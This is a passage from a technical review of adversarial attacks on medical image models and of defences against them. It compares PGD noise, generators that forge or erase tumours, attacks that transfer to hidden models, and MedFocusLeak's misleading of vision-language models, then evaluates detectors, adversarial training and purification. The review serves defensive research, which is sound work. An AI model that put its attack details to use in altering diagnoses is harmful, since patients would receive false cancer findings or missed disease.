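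| ChatGPT X-rays | text | none | yes, a new picture | radiologists, in part; no diagnostic model tested |

All five attacks that did not use the victim model change the image visibly. Without a signal from that model, a generator cannot learn which faint patterns the model responds to, so it has to draw something that any competent reader would take for disease. An attack that uses the victim's gradients can leave the visible content unchanged, but then PGD is a direct alternative.

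### Speed

A trained generator makes an adversarial image in one pass, while PGD computes a new gradient at every step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests both methods on the same medical models. Its generator, a U-Net, takes an image and outputs noise to add to it. The generator is trained only to lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer, with a cap on the noise. The method resembles AdvGAN but is simpler, with no discriminator. The table shows how often each classifier was still right. The caps are in grey levels out of 255. The paper gives no unit for the generator's caps, but this is the natural reading.

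| | Skin cancer | Diabetic eye disease |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| PGD, 1 step, cap of 2 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| PGD, 4 steps, cap of 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Generator, cap of 7 | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| Generator, cap of 11 | 21.9% | 23.0% |

A single PGD step, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, did more damage than the generator while changing each pixel less than a fifth as much. PGD optimises the noise for each image, while the generator has to learn one rule that works for all of them. That rule carried over to new patients, as the generator cut the classifier's accuracy to 21.7% on the skin images it had trained on and to almost the same level on the validation images in the table.

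The generator may also have learned a crude rule. It left the skin classifier with an AUC of 0.49, whereas PGD drove the AUC to 0.000. An AUC of 0.49 means the classifier's scores were in roughly random order, yet its accuracy was only 22%. The simplest explanation is that one class is rare and the classifier now assigns most images to it. If that class is melanoma, the generator mostly learned to cause false alarms, which doesn't help an attacker who wants a cancer missed.

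The generator doesn't need the victim model after training, but anyone who had the model's parameters for training could have kept a copy and run PGD later. The generator's speed only helps when an attacker has to alter many images, or alter them on a device too weak to run the diagnostic model.

### Reaching a model the attacker cannot see

An attacker outside the company that makes the diagnostic software will rarely have the model's parameters, so a gradient attack then depends on transfer from a substitute network. Transfer worked well for Finlayson and colleagues, but their substitute closely resembled the target.

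Bortsova and colleagues measured how much such similarities matter, using retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes that might contain breast cancer. They split each training set in half, trained the target network on one half, and trained substitutes on the same half, the other half, or only part of the other half. The table gives the target's AUC for randomly initialised networks, averaged over FGSM and PGD and over two architectures.

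| Substitute network | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same architecture, half as many other images | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Other architecture, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Other architecture, other images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

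Training the two networks on different images weakened the attack, even though both sets came from the same collection. A hospital's private images would probably differ more from the attacker's. Pretraining both networks on a large collection of everyday photographs made the attack on the retinal model far stronger, but it weakened the attack on the lymph node images, where the AUC rose from 0.41 to 0.61. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that pretraining helped the attacker most on the tasks where it also improved diagnosis most. They suggest that on those tasks the two networks keep more of what they learned from the photographs and so learn similar boundaries between healthy and diseased.

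A small training set protected some models. When the target had a tenth as many images as before and no pretraining, transferred noise lowered its AUC by 0.03 at most. But the retinal model was already weak, with an AUC of only 0.61 before the attack. Its pretrained counterpart fell from 0.88 to 0.13.

These experiments capped the noise at about 2.5 grey levels out of 255, and the researchers could already see it faintly on X-rays. Stronger noise transferred better but was easier to see. Bortsova and colleagues conclude that medical models may not be very easy to attack without inside knowledge.

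The effect of a convincing tumour should not depend on the victim's architecture in this way, because any useful cancer model has to respond to tumours. This is the best argument for a generator that changes the content, but it has only modest experimental support. CT-GAN tested only one model, Jekyll used test classifiers that closely resembled the attacker's own, and RoentMod did not count changed diagnoses.

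### Two recent attacks that rely on transfer

Transfer has improved since these studies. *LatAtk* trains a generator that adds noise only to the lesion, which a segmentation network first outlines. The generator learns to disturb the features that matter most to a substitute classifier, on the theory that other networks rely on similar features. A penalty preserves the image's fine texture. The paper uses each of four architectures in turn as the substitute and tests the attack on the other three and on a combination of all four.

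On photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, the generator's success rate ranged from 43% to 86% and averaged 55%, compared with an average of 23% for PGD on the same combinations. On retinal photographs in five grades, it ranged from 78% to 94% and averaged 90%, compared with 79% for PGD. A trained generator can therefore do worse than PGD when the attacker has the victim model, as in the study by Xu and colleagues, but better when the attacker doesn't. PGD fits its noise closely to one network, including that network's peculiarities, whereas a generator that has to work on thousands of images may rely more on features that other networks share.

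The size of this advantage is uncertain. With only two classes of skin lesion, *LatAtk* had an average success rate of 37%, about 1.5 percentage points ahead of its best rival, and other methods beat it in a number of the retinal tests. It also counts as successes images that the target would have misclassified anyway, and the retinal classifiers were wrong about 13% to 18% of unaltered images. The paper gives the noise limit as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, and noise that is invisible at 0.01 could be obvious at 0.1.

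Some of the comparison figures also look wrong. VMI-FGSM, the strongest rival on the seven-class skin images, is a gradient attack, and it scores exactly 57.81% against the ResNet50 network whichever of three other networks supplies the gradients. Identical scores are very unlikely, because the attack's noise depends on which network supplies them.

The other attack needs no trained generator. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) used gradients to mislead vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Their method, MedFocusLeak, outlines the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis and leaves it untouched. It then changes ten square patches of background over 300 steps, so that four publicly available image networks associate them with a false diagnosis written by a language model. Another loss term shifts the model's attention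 from the lesion to these patches.

The researchers applied the attack to 1,000 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms and skin photographs, and tested the results on six models. A language model judged how far each answer had moved to a false but plausible finding. The combined score multiplies that judgement by the similarity between the altered image and the original:

| Model | Combined score |
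|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.63 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.41 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.34 |

These are ratings, not the share of diagnoses that changed. A separate test on 100 chest X-rays counted an attack as successful if the model named the wrong class, and the success rate against BioMedLlama-Vision was above 90%. The paper's text describes the GPT-5 result as nearly double that of the best earlier attack, given as 0.225, but its table lists an earlier attack at 0.33, which makes the improvement closer to a quarter.

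MedFocusLeak shows that a gradient attack can mislead commercial models whose parameters are secret, but it needs stronger noise, which it adds only to the background. The cap was 16 grey levels, about six times the level that Bortsova and colleagues could already see on X-rays. With a cap of 4, the judge's score fell from 0.74 to 0.43 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.48 to 0.33 for Gemini. The attack also has less background to alter on microscope slides, where tissue fills most of the picture.

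### An image that agrees with the wrong diagnosis

When a doctor signs the report, the conditional generator's clearest advantage is that the doctor sees the false disease too. The reader studies of CT-GAN and Jekyll support this. Adversarial noise, including MedFocusLeak's, gives a doctor no reason to change the diagnosis.

Finlayson and colleagues reply that specialists often disagree about scans, even on well-defined tasks. An attacker who adds noise only to borderline cases can therefore choose images on which a human reviewer could not confidently say that the model was wrong. For example, a dermatologist who wants to bill for unnecessary operations could leave images of obviously harmless moles unchanged and add noise to the doubtful ones so that the model labels them "malignant".

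This works for an attacker who needs many small errors and doesn't mind which patients they affect, but not for one who wants a particular healthy person diagnosed with cancer, since that person's scan is unlikely to be borderline. The reply also becomes stronger as human checks become rarer, because the generator loses its main advantage if nobody looks at the image.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that their attack can deceive human experts, but their evidence is weak. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated how well the altered images preserved image quality. The average score was 3.5, compared with 3.1 and 1.5 for two earlier attacks. Good image quality may keep a doctor from suspecting tampering, but it doesn't lead the doctor to the false diagnosis.

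### Detectors built for noise

The noise that misleads a medical model can be easy for software to find. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers of retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images with four methods, including FGSM and PGD. With full access to the models, and changing each pixel by at most one grey level out of 255, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on retinal photographs and chest X-rays and to 0.4% on skin images.

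Ma and colleagues argue that medical models are easier to fool than models of everyday photographs, which often take changes of more than 8 levels to fool. That figure comes from targeted attacks, which have to produce one chosen wrong answer, while the medical attacks could produce any wrong answer, so the difference is probably smaller than it looks. They attribute the difference mainly to networks that are larger than a simple medical task requires, which makes the loss rise steeply around each image.

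They then trained detectors on the values $z$ that the classifier computes inside its last layers. One of them, the kernel density detector, measures how close an image lies to the training images $X_k$ of its class $k$:

$$\text{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{u \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x) - z(u)\rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A training image at distance $\sigma$ adds 0.37 to the sum, and one at distance $3\sigma$ adds 0.0001. The score is therefore high for an image that resembles many others of its class and almost zero for one that resembles none. This detector reached an AUC above 0.99 for every attack on every task. A second detector, trained directly on the internal values, stayed above 0.98, and a version trained only on FGSM noise also detected the other three kinds perfectly. Two other detectors were less reliable, and one scored only 0.65 against FGSM on skin images.

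Ma and colleagues attribute the good results to where the noise acts. On a photograph of a cat, an attack may shift the network's attention from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. On a medical image, it shifts attention from the lesion to regions unrelated to the diagnosis, and the network's internal values then look unlike those of any real case.

These attacks were not designed to avoid detection. Bortsova and colleagues point out that attackers can easily get past many defences once they know about them. The result therefore holds for an attacker who uses PGD without modifying it to avoid detection.

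A generated tumour should be much harder for such a detector to find. If the model's internal values for the altered scan resemble those of real cancer patients, the density score will be high. This is an inference, since all four attacks in the study add noise. Ma and colleagues suggest that attacks on the diseased region might be harder to detect. *LatAtk* attacks that region and MedFocusLeak attacks outside it, but neither paper reports a test against detectors of this kind. Such a test would be especially informative for MedFocusLeak, which deliberately draws attention away from the lesion. The defences tested against MedFocusLeak, such as added random noise, lowered the judge's score from 0.75 to about 0.51 for Qwen2.5-VL.

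A generated image that escapes a noise detector can still be detected in other ways. MesoNet, for example, distinguished Jekyll's X-rays from real ones almost perfectly. Hospitals have reason to screen for both noise and traces of generators, because screening only for noise would miss the generated images and screening only for those traces might miss PGD attacks.

### Varied outputs

A generator can produce many different tumours for the same patient, or images of many different patients, by starting from different random numbers. This could help someone who commits fraud repeatedly, because an insurer can compare each new image with those already submitted, as Finlayson and colleagues propose. A clinic that submitted the same diseased X-ray for twenty patients would soon be caught.

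However, PGD noise doesn't create duplicates either, because each image still shows a different real patient. A generator's variety is therefore an advantage over copying someone else's scan, but not over PGD. That variety is also far from guaranteed, since AdvGAN and Jekyll turn one source image into one result and a GAN can lose variety during training.

Variety matters more once the defender learns from the attacks. Finlayson and colleagues also tested an adversarial patch, a small picture that an attacker optimises once and can then paste onto any image. It reduced a separately trained model's accuracy to 3.9% on retinal photographs, 9.7% on chest X-rays and 1.4% on skin images, transferring better than PGD on the X-rays and skin images. But anyone who has seen the patch once can search for it. A generator that draws a new lesion every time leaves no fixed pattern to search for except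 the traces of its architecture.

### What the generator costs

Bortsova and colleagues considered content changes but left them out of their study because they judged noise to be a more feasible and likely attack. Noise below a fixed limit is guaranteed to look realistic and cannot change the anatomy. A generator offers no such guarantee and may alter structures the attacker wanted to keep. It can also be hard to train and needs a lot of data.

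Among the attacks in the table, Jekyll needed a separate generator and a new set of labelled images for each disease, and CT-GAN draws only nodules. A generator trained on images from one hospital's scanner may produce the wrong texture for another hospital's scanner. Many of the generators also left artefacts or worked below clinical resolution, whereas PGD starts from the full-size scan and changes each pixel only slightly.

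Gradient attacks have less of an advantage when the victim model is secret, because the attacker then also needs data to train a substitute. In the retinal experiment, where the substitute and target had the same architecture, halving the substitute's training set from about 39,000 photographs to 19,500 weakened the attack, raising the target's AUC under attack from 0.56 to 0.75. Text-guided tools such as RoentMod, which needs no further training, have also removed much of the effort of using a generator.

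Both kinds of attack require the attacker to change the digital file between the scanner and the reader, which for an outsider means a break-in. The patch is an exception. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an ophthalmologist could stick one to the camera lens, so that every photograph contains it from the start. They only pasted the patch into digital images, so it remains untested on a real lens. Anyone who looked at the photographs would also notice it.

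### Which attacker would choose which

The choice of attack depends mainly on who will look at the image afterwards. Finlayson and colleagues describe the financial motives in detail. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate put the cost of medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Such sums could tempt both clinics that need a model's confirmation and insurers that have to pay to alter images. For example, an insurer that must cover eye surgery whenever a model confirms the diagnosis could add noise to mildly positive photographs to pay for fewer operations.

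Noise is usually the better choice for these attackers. They only have to fool the model, the money comes from many routine cases, and the clinic or insurer already handles the files. Changing the image's content would add a risk, because a later doctor could compare the false picture in the record with the patient.

Finlayson and colleagues' example of a drug trial is less convincing. They argue that a company could add noise to CT scans so that a model measures smaller tumours, and that the result would stand even if the company published the images. But an independent radiologist who measured the tumours again would get their true size. If a generator had shrunk the tumours in the images, the radiologist would get the smaller size too. The possibility of a second reading therefore favours using a generator here, and the money at stake might justify its cost. By one estimate, the median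 cancer drug had brought in $1.67 billion four years after approval.

Someone who wants to harm a particular patient would also need a content change if a radiologist reads the scan. Examples are CT-GAN's scenario of a political candidate with an invented cancer and the removal of a real tumour. An intruder on the hospital's network who knows nothing about its diagnostic software would also prefer a content change, because adding a nodule doesn't require a substitute model. Someone with no technical skill who wants to support a false injury claim could ask a commercial image generator for an X-ray.

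These are arguments about incentives, not records of crimes. Finlayson and colleagues call their examples hypothetical, and the fraud they document involved no adversarial images. A dermatologist in Florida, for instance, received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. The CT-GAN researchers intercepted scans in an authorised test.

There is firmer evidence that outsiders could reach the images. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, which anyone could open without hacking tools. This shows weak security, but someone who can read an image can't necessarily replace it before a doctor sees it. None of this evidence settles whether anyone has altered a real patient's scan to mislead a model.

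### Forgery or model failure?

If a generator draws a tumour and the diagnostic model detects it, the model's output is correct for that image. On this view, CT-GAN forges scans but reveals no weakness in the model. Bortsova and colleagues similarly reserve the term "adversarial attack" for manipulations that preserve what an image shows, and treat adding or removing disease as a different kind of manipulation.

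The objection is right about the model. A scan from a patient with a tumour could be identical to a scan from a healthy patient into which a generator has drawn the same tumour. The model would receive the same pixels both times, so it would have to give the same answer, and one of the answers would be wrong. Training can't change that, because a model that learned to ignore such tumours would also miss the real one.

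The usual reply is that safety is about the patient. The software's accurate description of the picture doesn't help a healthy woman who is told she has cancer. Hospitals use the model to learn about her body, and the picture matters only as evidence. By this standard the whole system has failed, including the network that delivered the file and the radiologist who trusted it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are assessing different things, but they recommend different work. If the problem is a model that misreads genuine images, its developers should make it less sensitive to small changes, for instance by training it on adversarial noise. If the problem is forged images, reading them more accurately won't help. The hospital has to establish that the file is the one the scanner made, or look for evidence outside the image, such as an earlier scan or a biopsy.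 Someone who cares only about the patient will want both kinds of defence, as well as software that looks for traces of a generator. Real forgeries contain such traces, unlike the perfect one in the thought experiment.

Several of the attacks mix changes that would alter a doctor's diagnosis with changes that mislead only the model. The Pittsburgh mammogram generators may have added noise as well as lesions, and the text-guided X-ray attack changed a clinician's reading of some images but not others. A developer cannot tell from a combined success rate how much a more robust model would help. To find out, researchers would have to show every altered image to doctors who don't know what it is meant to contain, then count the model's errors separately for images where the doctors' diagnosis changed and images where it did not.

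## Detecting, cleaning and training on generated images

Researchers have used machine learning against adversarial images in four ways: to train the diagnostic model on adversarial images, to clean each image before diagnosis, to detect generated content, and to treat scans in advance so that later tampering shows. (Digital signatures, which prove where a file came from, don't depend on machine learning.)

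### Training on adversarial images

Adversarial training builds an attack into every step of training. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack. For each training image $x$, it searches, usually with PGD, for the noise $\delta$ of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel that raises the loss most. The outer part then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered image, which keeps its original label $y$.

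The inner part can be solved exactly for the three-pixel classifier in the AdvGAN example, $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 1$. If each pixel may change by 0.1, the worst change raises $s$ by $0.1(3+2+1) = 0.6$. This moves the healthy patient's score from −0.5 to 0.1 and changes the answer to "diseased". A classifier that used only the first pixel, $s = 3x_1 - 1.7$, would also give this patient −0.5, but the worst change would add only 0.3, so the answer would stay "healthy". Adversarial training favours the second classifier, which reduces ordinary accuracy if the other two pixels hold real evidence of disease.

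Dong and colleagues measured this drawback with several versions of adversarial training. The table gives the accuracy of a small network, ResNet-18, in sorting retinal photographs into healthy and diseased. AutoAttack is a standard series of strong attacks, run here with full access to the trained model. The caps are in grey levels out of 255.

| Training | No attack | AutoAttack, cap of 2 | AutoAttack, cap of 8 |
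|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD noise | 58.8% | 55.2% | 42.1% |
| Mixed noise strengths (MPAdvT) | 59.5% | 55.6% | 42.7% |
| TRADES | 62.1% | 55.8% | 25.4% |
| HAT | 62.5% | 53.8% | 20.0% |
| MART | 55.0% | 54.6% | 49.2% |

MART looks like the most robust version, and this may be partly because its model hardly responds to the photograph. A model that gave every patient the same answer would resist any attack perfectly, and its accuracy would equal the share of patients with that diagnosis, which could easily be 55% with two classes.

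The loss of 12.5 percentage points from PGD training affects every patient, but only those whose images have been attacked benefit. The training would raise overall accuracy here only if more than 23% of all photographs were attacked. A hospital might still accept some loss, since an attacker can choose the most harmful errors, but it would need much more protection for each point of accuracy lost.

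The trade-off was better on other tasks. With a larger network and four grades of eye disease, HAT lowered ordinary accuracy only from 63.7% to 61.2% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 43.9%. For chest X-rays, training with a cap of 4 improved the AUC on unaltered images from 0.710 to 0.736. Dong and colleagues suggest that weak noise adds useful variety to medical images, which otherwise look much alike. But PGD with the same cap reduced that model's AUC to 0.517, close to chance.

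The defence worked very well against noise transferred from another network. With the noise capped at 8, the ordinary retinal model's accuracy was 10.4% and the PGD-trained model's was 55.8%, only three percentage points below its accuracy without an attack. An outsider without the model's parameters would therefore gain little from using PGD to attack the PGD-trained model.

All of this concerns noise-like changes. A generator $G$ with parameters $\phi$ can take the place of PGD and supply the training images:

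$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, G_\phi(x), y)\big]$$

Training alternates between the generator and the diagnostic model, as it does between the two networks of a GAN. An AdvGAN-style generator only adds noise, so the label $y$ remains correct. If the generator instead adds signs of disease to a healthy image, neither label works, because keeping "healthy" teaches the model to miss real disease, and changing it to "diseased" makes the model more likely to accept the next forgery as real disease.

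A generator is more useful for changes that shouldn't affect the diagnosis, such as a slightly different posture or contrast, or the artefacts that GANs leave. The label is then correct, and the changes are much larger than a per-pixel limit would allow. The digit experiments in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* suggest that one round of training on such images would not be enough, because after the classifier was trained on images it had misclassified, the generator produced new ones that it also misclassified.

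### Cleaning the image before diagnosis

Adversarial training requires a hospital or its supplier to retrain the diagnostic model. Purification leaves the model alone and puts a cleaning step $\psi$ in front of it. Dong and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\psi \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(\psi(x+\delta)), y) + \lambda\, L(f(\psi(x)), y)\big]$$

where $f$ is the fixed diagnostic model. The first term rewards a correct diagnosis after the cleaning of an attacked image. The second does the same for an image that nobody has touched, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The second term matters a great deal in medicine. Dong and colleagues point out that the informative part of a scan often covers only a few pixels, so cleaning can remove the very thing the doctor is looking for.

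The simplest cleaner is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, which tends to remove faint noise. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024) put one in front of models that look for pneumonia in children's chest X-rays, and tested it against FGSM and PGD at five noise strengths (*Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*). PGD reduced accuracy by up to 67%, and the autoencoder raised it again by up to 16%. If both figures are percentage points, the largest recovery was about a quarter of the largest loss, though the two may come from different settings.

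An autoencoder also tends to blur images, so another option is to train the cleaner with a discriminator. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026) present such a cleaner, AdvPurify-GAN, in *Purifying medical images with generative adversarial networks*. In the abstract, they claim better results than earlier purifiers and adversarial training "under standard attacks", but give no figures. They also claim to be the first to use purification for medical images. This can be true only in a narrow sense, because the survey by Dong and colleagues had already described several cleaning methods, including one that moves a scan closer to the range of legitimate images before a segmentation network outlines the organs.

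To clean a suspect image with a diffusion model, the program first adds random noise, using the same formula as in training, and the model then removes the noise. Suppose brightness runs from −1 to 1 and an attacker has changed each pixel by up to 8 grey levels out of 255, which is 0.063 on this scale. At a step where $\alpha_t = 0.96$, the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, more than three times the attacker's largest change. The model was trained only on real scans, so nothing in its training leads it to restore the attacker's pattern when it removes the noise.

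A real sign of disease can be as faint as the attacker's noise. The edge of a small pneumothorax might differ from its surroundings by no more than 0.06, so the noise added to remove the attack would hide the edge too. The cleaning model would then fill in whatever is most common at that spot, which is usually healthy lung. Adding less noise preserves the edge, but the attack may also survive. MedRDF, a method in the survey, makes many noisy copies of an image, cleans each one, runs the diagnostic model on them and counts the results as votes. If the vote is close, the doctor at least knows that the result is unreliable.

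A cleaner is unlikely to restore an erased tumour because, like a diagnostic model, it works only from the pixels. If it drew a tumour into this patient's scan, it would also draw one into any healthy patient's scan that looked the same. It also could not remove an added tumour without removing real ones that look like it.

Traces of the generator might show that someone has redrawn a particular spot, but not what was there before. Cleaning an image may remove the traces that a detector needs, so a hospital that uses both should run the detector on the original file.

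### Detectors that learn from fakes

A supervised detector is a classifier trained to distinguish real scans from altered ones. Mangaokar and colleagues found that such a detector recognised Jekyll's X-rays almost perfectly, but did worse once the generator was modified. Images from a generator missing from the training data are therefore a harder test of a detector.

Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *HexMIL*, ran this test on CT scans with lung nodules added or removed. They trained each detector on one of four sets of scans (one from each of the three *M3Dsynth* generators, plus the CT-GAN scans) and tested it on the other three.

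Their own detector deals with the small size of the altered area. A slice of 512 by 512 pixels yields 225 overlapping patches, and an altered nodule touches only a handful of them, so a plain average over all patches would bury the evidence. HexMIL learns a weight for every patch and combines the patches into a description of the slice:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{n} \alpha_{k,n} h_{k,n}$$

Here $h_{k,n}$ is a list of numbers that describes patch $n$ of slice $k$, and the weights $\alpha_{k,n}$ add up to 1. A second set of weights combines 32 slices in the same way. For a longer scan, the program repeats this for each block of 32 slices and keeps the highest score. With plain averages instead of learned weights, the AUC on unseen generators was 0.75. The learned weights raised it to 0.87, and adding information about the position of each slice raised it to 0.92.

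The best of the 14 rival detectors, ManTraNet, averaged 0.83, and the worst averaged 0.62. HexMIL's results for individual pairs ranged from 0.84 to 0.99. Radiologists can also use the weights to see where to look. On unseen generators, the point with the highest weight lay inside the altered area 71% of the time, although nobody had marked those areas for training.

The detector trained on the first *M3Dsynth* generator scored 0.88 on CT-GAN's scans, less than the detectors trained on CycleGAN (0.94) or on the diffusion model (0.91). This is surprising because the first generator uses the same network as CT-GAN. The traces may therefore depend as much on how researchers cut out, rescale and paste back the cube as on the generator. That would limit what the test shows, because all four sets come from the same public collection of chest scans, and the three in *M3Dsynth* share one way of cutting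 and pasting. Pontorno and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test scans from other hospitals and other parts of the body. They also report results for added and removed nodules together, which could hide a weakness on removals.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CTForensics*, used more generators. They trained a detector on 23,000 real slices and 23,000 from a single GAN, then tested it on ten generators, nine of which were not used in training. The detector separates a slice's fine detail from its smooth structure and also examines its frequency spectrum, where generated slices tend to show streaks and other irregularities. Its average accuracy was 96.0%.

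This figure is hard to interpret because every real training and test slice came from one collection, CT-RATE, while the CT-GAN slices in the test came from elsewhere. A detector that had only learned to recognise the scanners and file processing behind CT-RATE would label everything else fake and score very well. A fairer test would compare each altered slice with its original. Part of the test in *MedForge* has the same problem. Its detector kept an accuracy above 89% on four sets from unseen generators, but two of the sets contained only fakes, and the real X-rays used for comparison came from another collection.

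A detector's accuracy also depends on its threshold. Li and colleagues' detector had an average precision of 99.96%, a measure that, like the AUC, depends only on how the scores rank the images. Since the ranking was almost perfect, an accuracy of 96% means that the fixed threshold was in the wrong place for some of the generators. A hospital has to set its threshold before it knows which generator an attacker will use.

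These detectors look for generated tissue, so they address content changes and not noise-like ones.

### Detectors trained only on real scans

A detector trained only on real scans cannot overfit to one generator's fakes. Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues, including Mirsky of the CT-GAN study, built one from a diffusion model in *Back-in-Time Diffusion* (2024). It treats a suspect scan as a slightly noisy image, uses the model to remove what looks like noise, and measures how much the scan changes. Generated tissue should change differently from real tissue.

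Grabovski and colleagues tested their method on CT scans altered by CT-GAN and on CT and MRI scans altered by Stable Diffusion. The abstract gives an average AUC of 0.90 for added tumours, against 0.79 for the best earlier detector of this type, and 0.96 for removed ones, against 0.91. For CT-GAN alone the AUC was lower, at 0.81 for added tumours and 0.55 for removed ones, which is little better than guessing. The average of 0.96 cannot include that 0.55, because even with perfect scores on the other two sets of removals, the average of all three would be 0.85. They say in their conclusion that their method, like all the others they tried, struggles with tumours that CT-GAN has removed.

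The method succeeds on Stable Diffusion's removals, so Pontorno and colleagues' description of it as weak on removals in general is too broad. Their explanation does fit CT-GAN, however. Its removal generator fills the gap with tissue that is statistically close to healthy lung, so a detector that relies on unusual tissue has little to detect.

The table sets the two approaches side by side for CT-GAN's scans. The studies used different test procedures, so small differences mean nothing.

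| Detector | Trained on | CT-GAN scans tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grabovski and colleagues | real scans only | tumours added | 0.81 |
| Grabovski and colleagues | real scans only | tumours removed | 0.55 |
| Pontorno and colleagues | real scans and one other generator | added and removed together | 0.88 to 0.94 |
| ManTraNet, same test | real scans and one other generator | added and removed together | 0.74 to 0.88 |

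If CT-GAN removed tumours about as often as it added them in the second study, HexMIL must have recognised many removals, because nearly guessing on half the scans would have kept its overall AUC well below 0.88. Examples of fakes, even from a different generator, therefore seem to help most with erased tumours. Radiologists find erasures especially hard to detect too, so hospitals would most need the software for these.

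### One altered scan in 10,000

Suppose a hospital group checks a million scans, of which one in 10,000 has been altered. Its detector flags 95% of altered scans (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of genuine ones (its specificity).

| | Altered | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
| Passed | 5 | 949,905 | 949,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are correct, or about one in 527. For at least half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most 95 of the 999,900 genuine scans, a specificity of about 99.99%. No detector described above has been shown to reach that. Published tests typically use balanced sets of real and fake images, which are poorly suited to measuring such small error rates.

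A second detector with the same accuracy would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would leave about 90 correct alarms and 2,500 false ones, so one alarm in 29 would be correct. But the same unusual scanner or metal implant could easily cause mistakes in both detectors, and then the second would add much less.

The same detector is far more useful when there is already reason to suspect tampering. If an insurer uses it only on disputed claims, and one in 20 of those contains an altered scan, half of its alarms will be correct. It can also serve as a first filter if the next check is cheap and automatic, such as a comparison with a copy kept on the scanner. It shouldn't be used to recall 50,000 patients for another CT scan, which would expose them to more radiation.

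### Protecting a scan in advance

*MITS-GAN* uses the attacker's method as a defence. It adds a faint, noise-like pattern to a genuine CT scan so that CT-GAN produces obvious damage if someone later uses it to alter the scan. The pattern targets the forger's generator rather than a diagnostic model.

A generator $G$ receives a slice $x$ and random noise $\delta$ and returns a protected slice $G(x, \delta)$. A discriminator $D$ compares protected slices with originals, which pushes $G$ to keep them alike. During training, a fixed copy of CT-GAN, $M$, then redraws a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the protected slice. The objective is

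$$\min_G \max_D \; L_d(D, G) - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M(G(x,\delta)) - G(x,\delta) \rVert_2^2$$

where $L_d$ is the usual GAN contest. The last term rewards $G$ when the redrawn square differs strongly from the protected slice. (The published formula has a plus sign, which would make $G$ reduce the damage, but the text says that training should increase it.)

The researchers held back a fifth of CT-GAN's 888 scans for testing. They measured the difference from the original scan with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the error grows. In the square CT-GAN had redrawn, the PSNR was 11.3 decibels with MITS-GAN's protection and 18.5 with TAFIM, an earlier method designed for photographs of faces. The typical errors were therefore about 27% and 12% of the brightness range.

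The root mean square error in the same comparison shows a much smaller advantage, with 84.3 for MITS-GAN and 79.5 for TAFIM, a difference of 6%. The two measures should agree if they use the same brightness scale, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The comparison also has no unprotected scan. A new tumour changes the square even when CT-GAN works perfectly, and the results don't separate that change from damage caused by the protection. The protection must cause some damage, because the PSNR fell from 18.8 to 11.3 as the researchers raised $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 1.

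They describe the protective pattern as imperceptible, but their figures make this doubtful. Over the whole image, a protected scan had a PSNR of 27.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 4% of the brightness range, or about 10 grey levels out of 255. Bortsova and colleagues could see noise of only 2.5 levels on X-rays. No radiologist compared the protected scans with the originals, and nobody tested a diagnostic model on them. The lack of a model test is a serious omission because a faint pattern optimised against one network might also disturb another.

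Timing is another weakness. The researchers argue that a hospital can add the pattern later, in the background, so the extra computation won't slow down scanning. But Mirsky and colleagues intercepted the scans on their way from the scanner. An attacker at that point would alter the scan before the hospital added the pattern, and the hospital would then add it to the altered scan.

MITS-GAN addresses content changes, and so far only those made by CT-GAN. A protective pattern that disrupts one generator may not disrupt a diffusion model. The pattern also does not help if someone replaces the whole scan, and any step that removes faint noise, such as purification, may remove it.

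### Testing against an informed attacker

Tests that apply a standard attack to a new defence don't show how an attacker who knows the defence would adapt, and they can make a weak defence look strong. Dong and colleagues' results for HAT with four grades of eye disease show how much the choice of attack matters. With changes capped at 8 grey levels, the small HAT-trained network had an accuracy of 13.3% against FGSM, 11.3% against PGD and 1.7% against AutoAttack. All three attacks used the model's parameters, and the accuracies differ only because some searches were more thorough.

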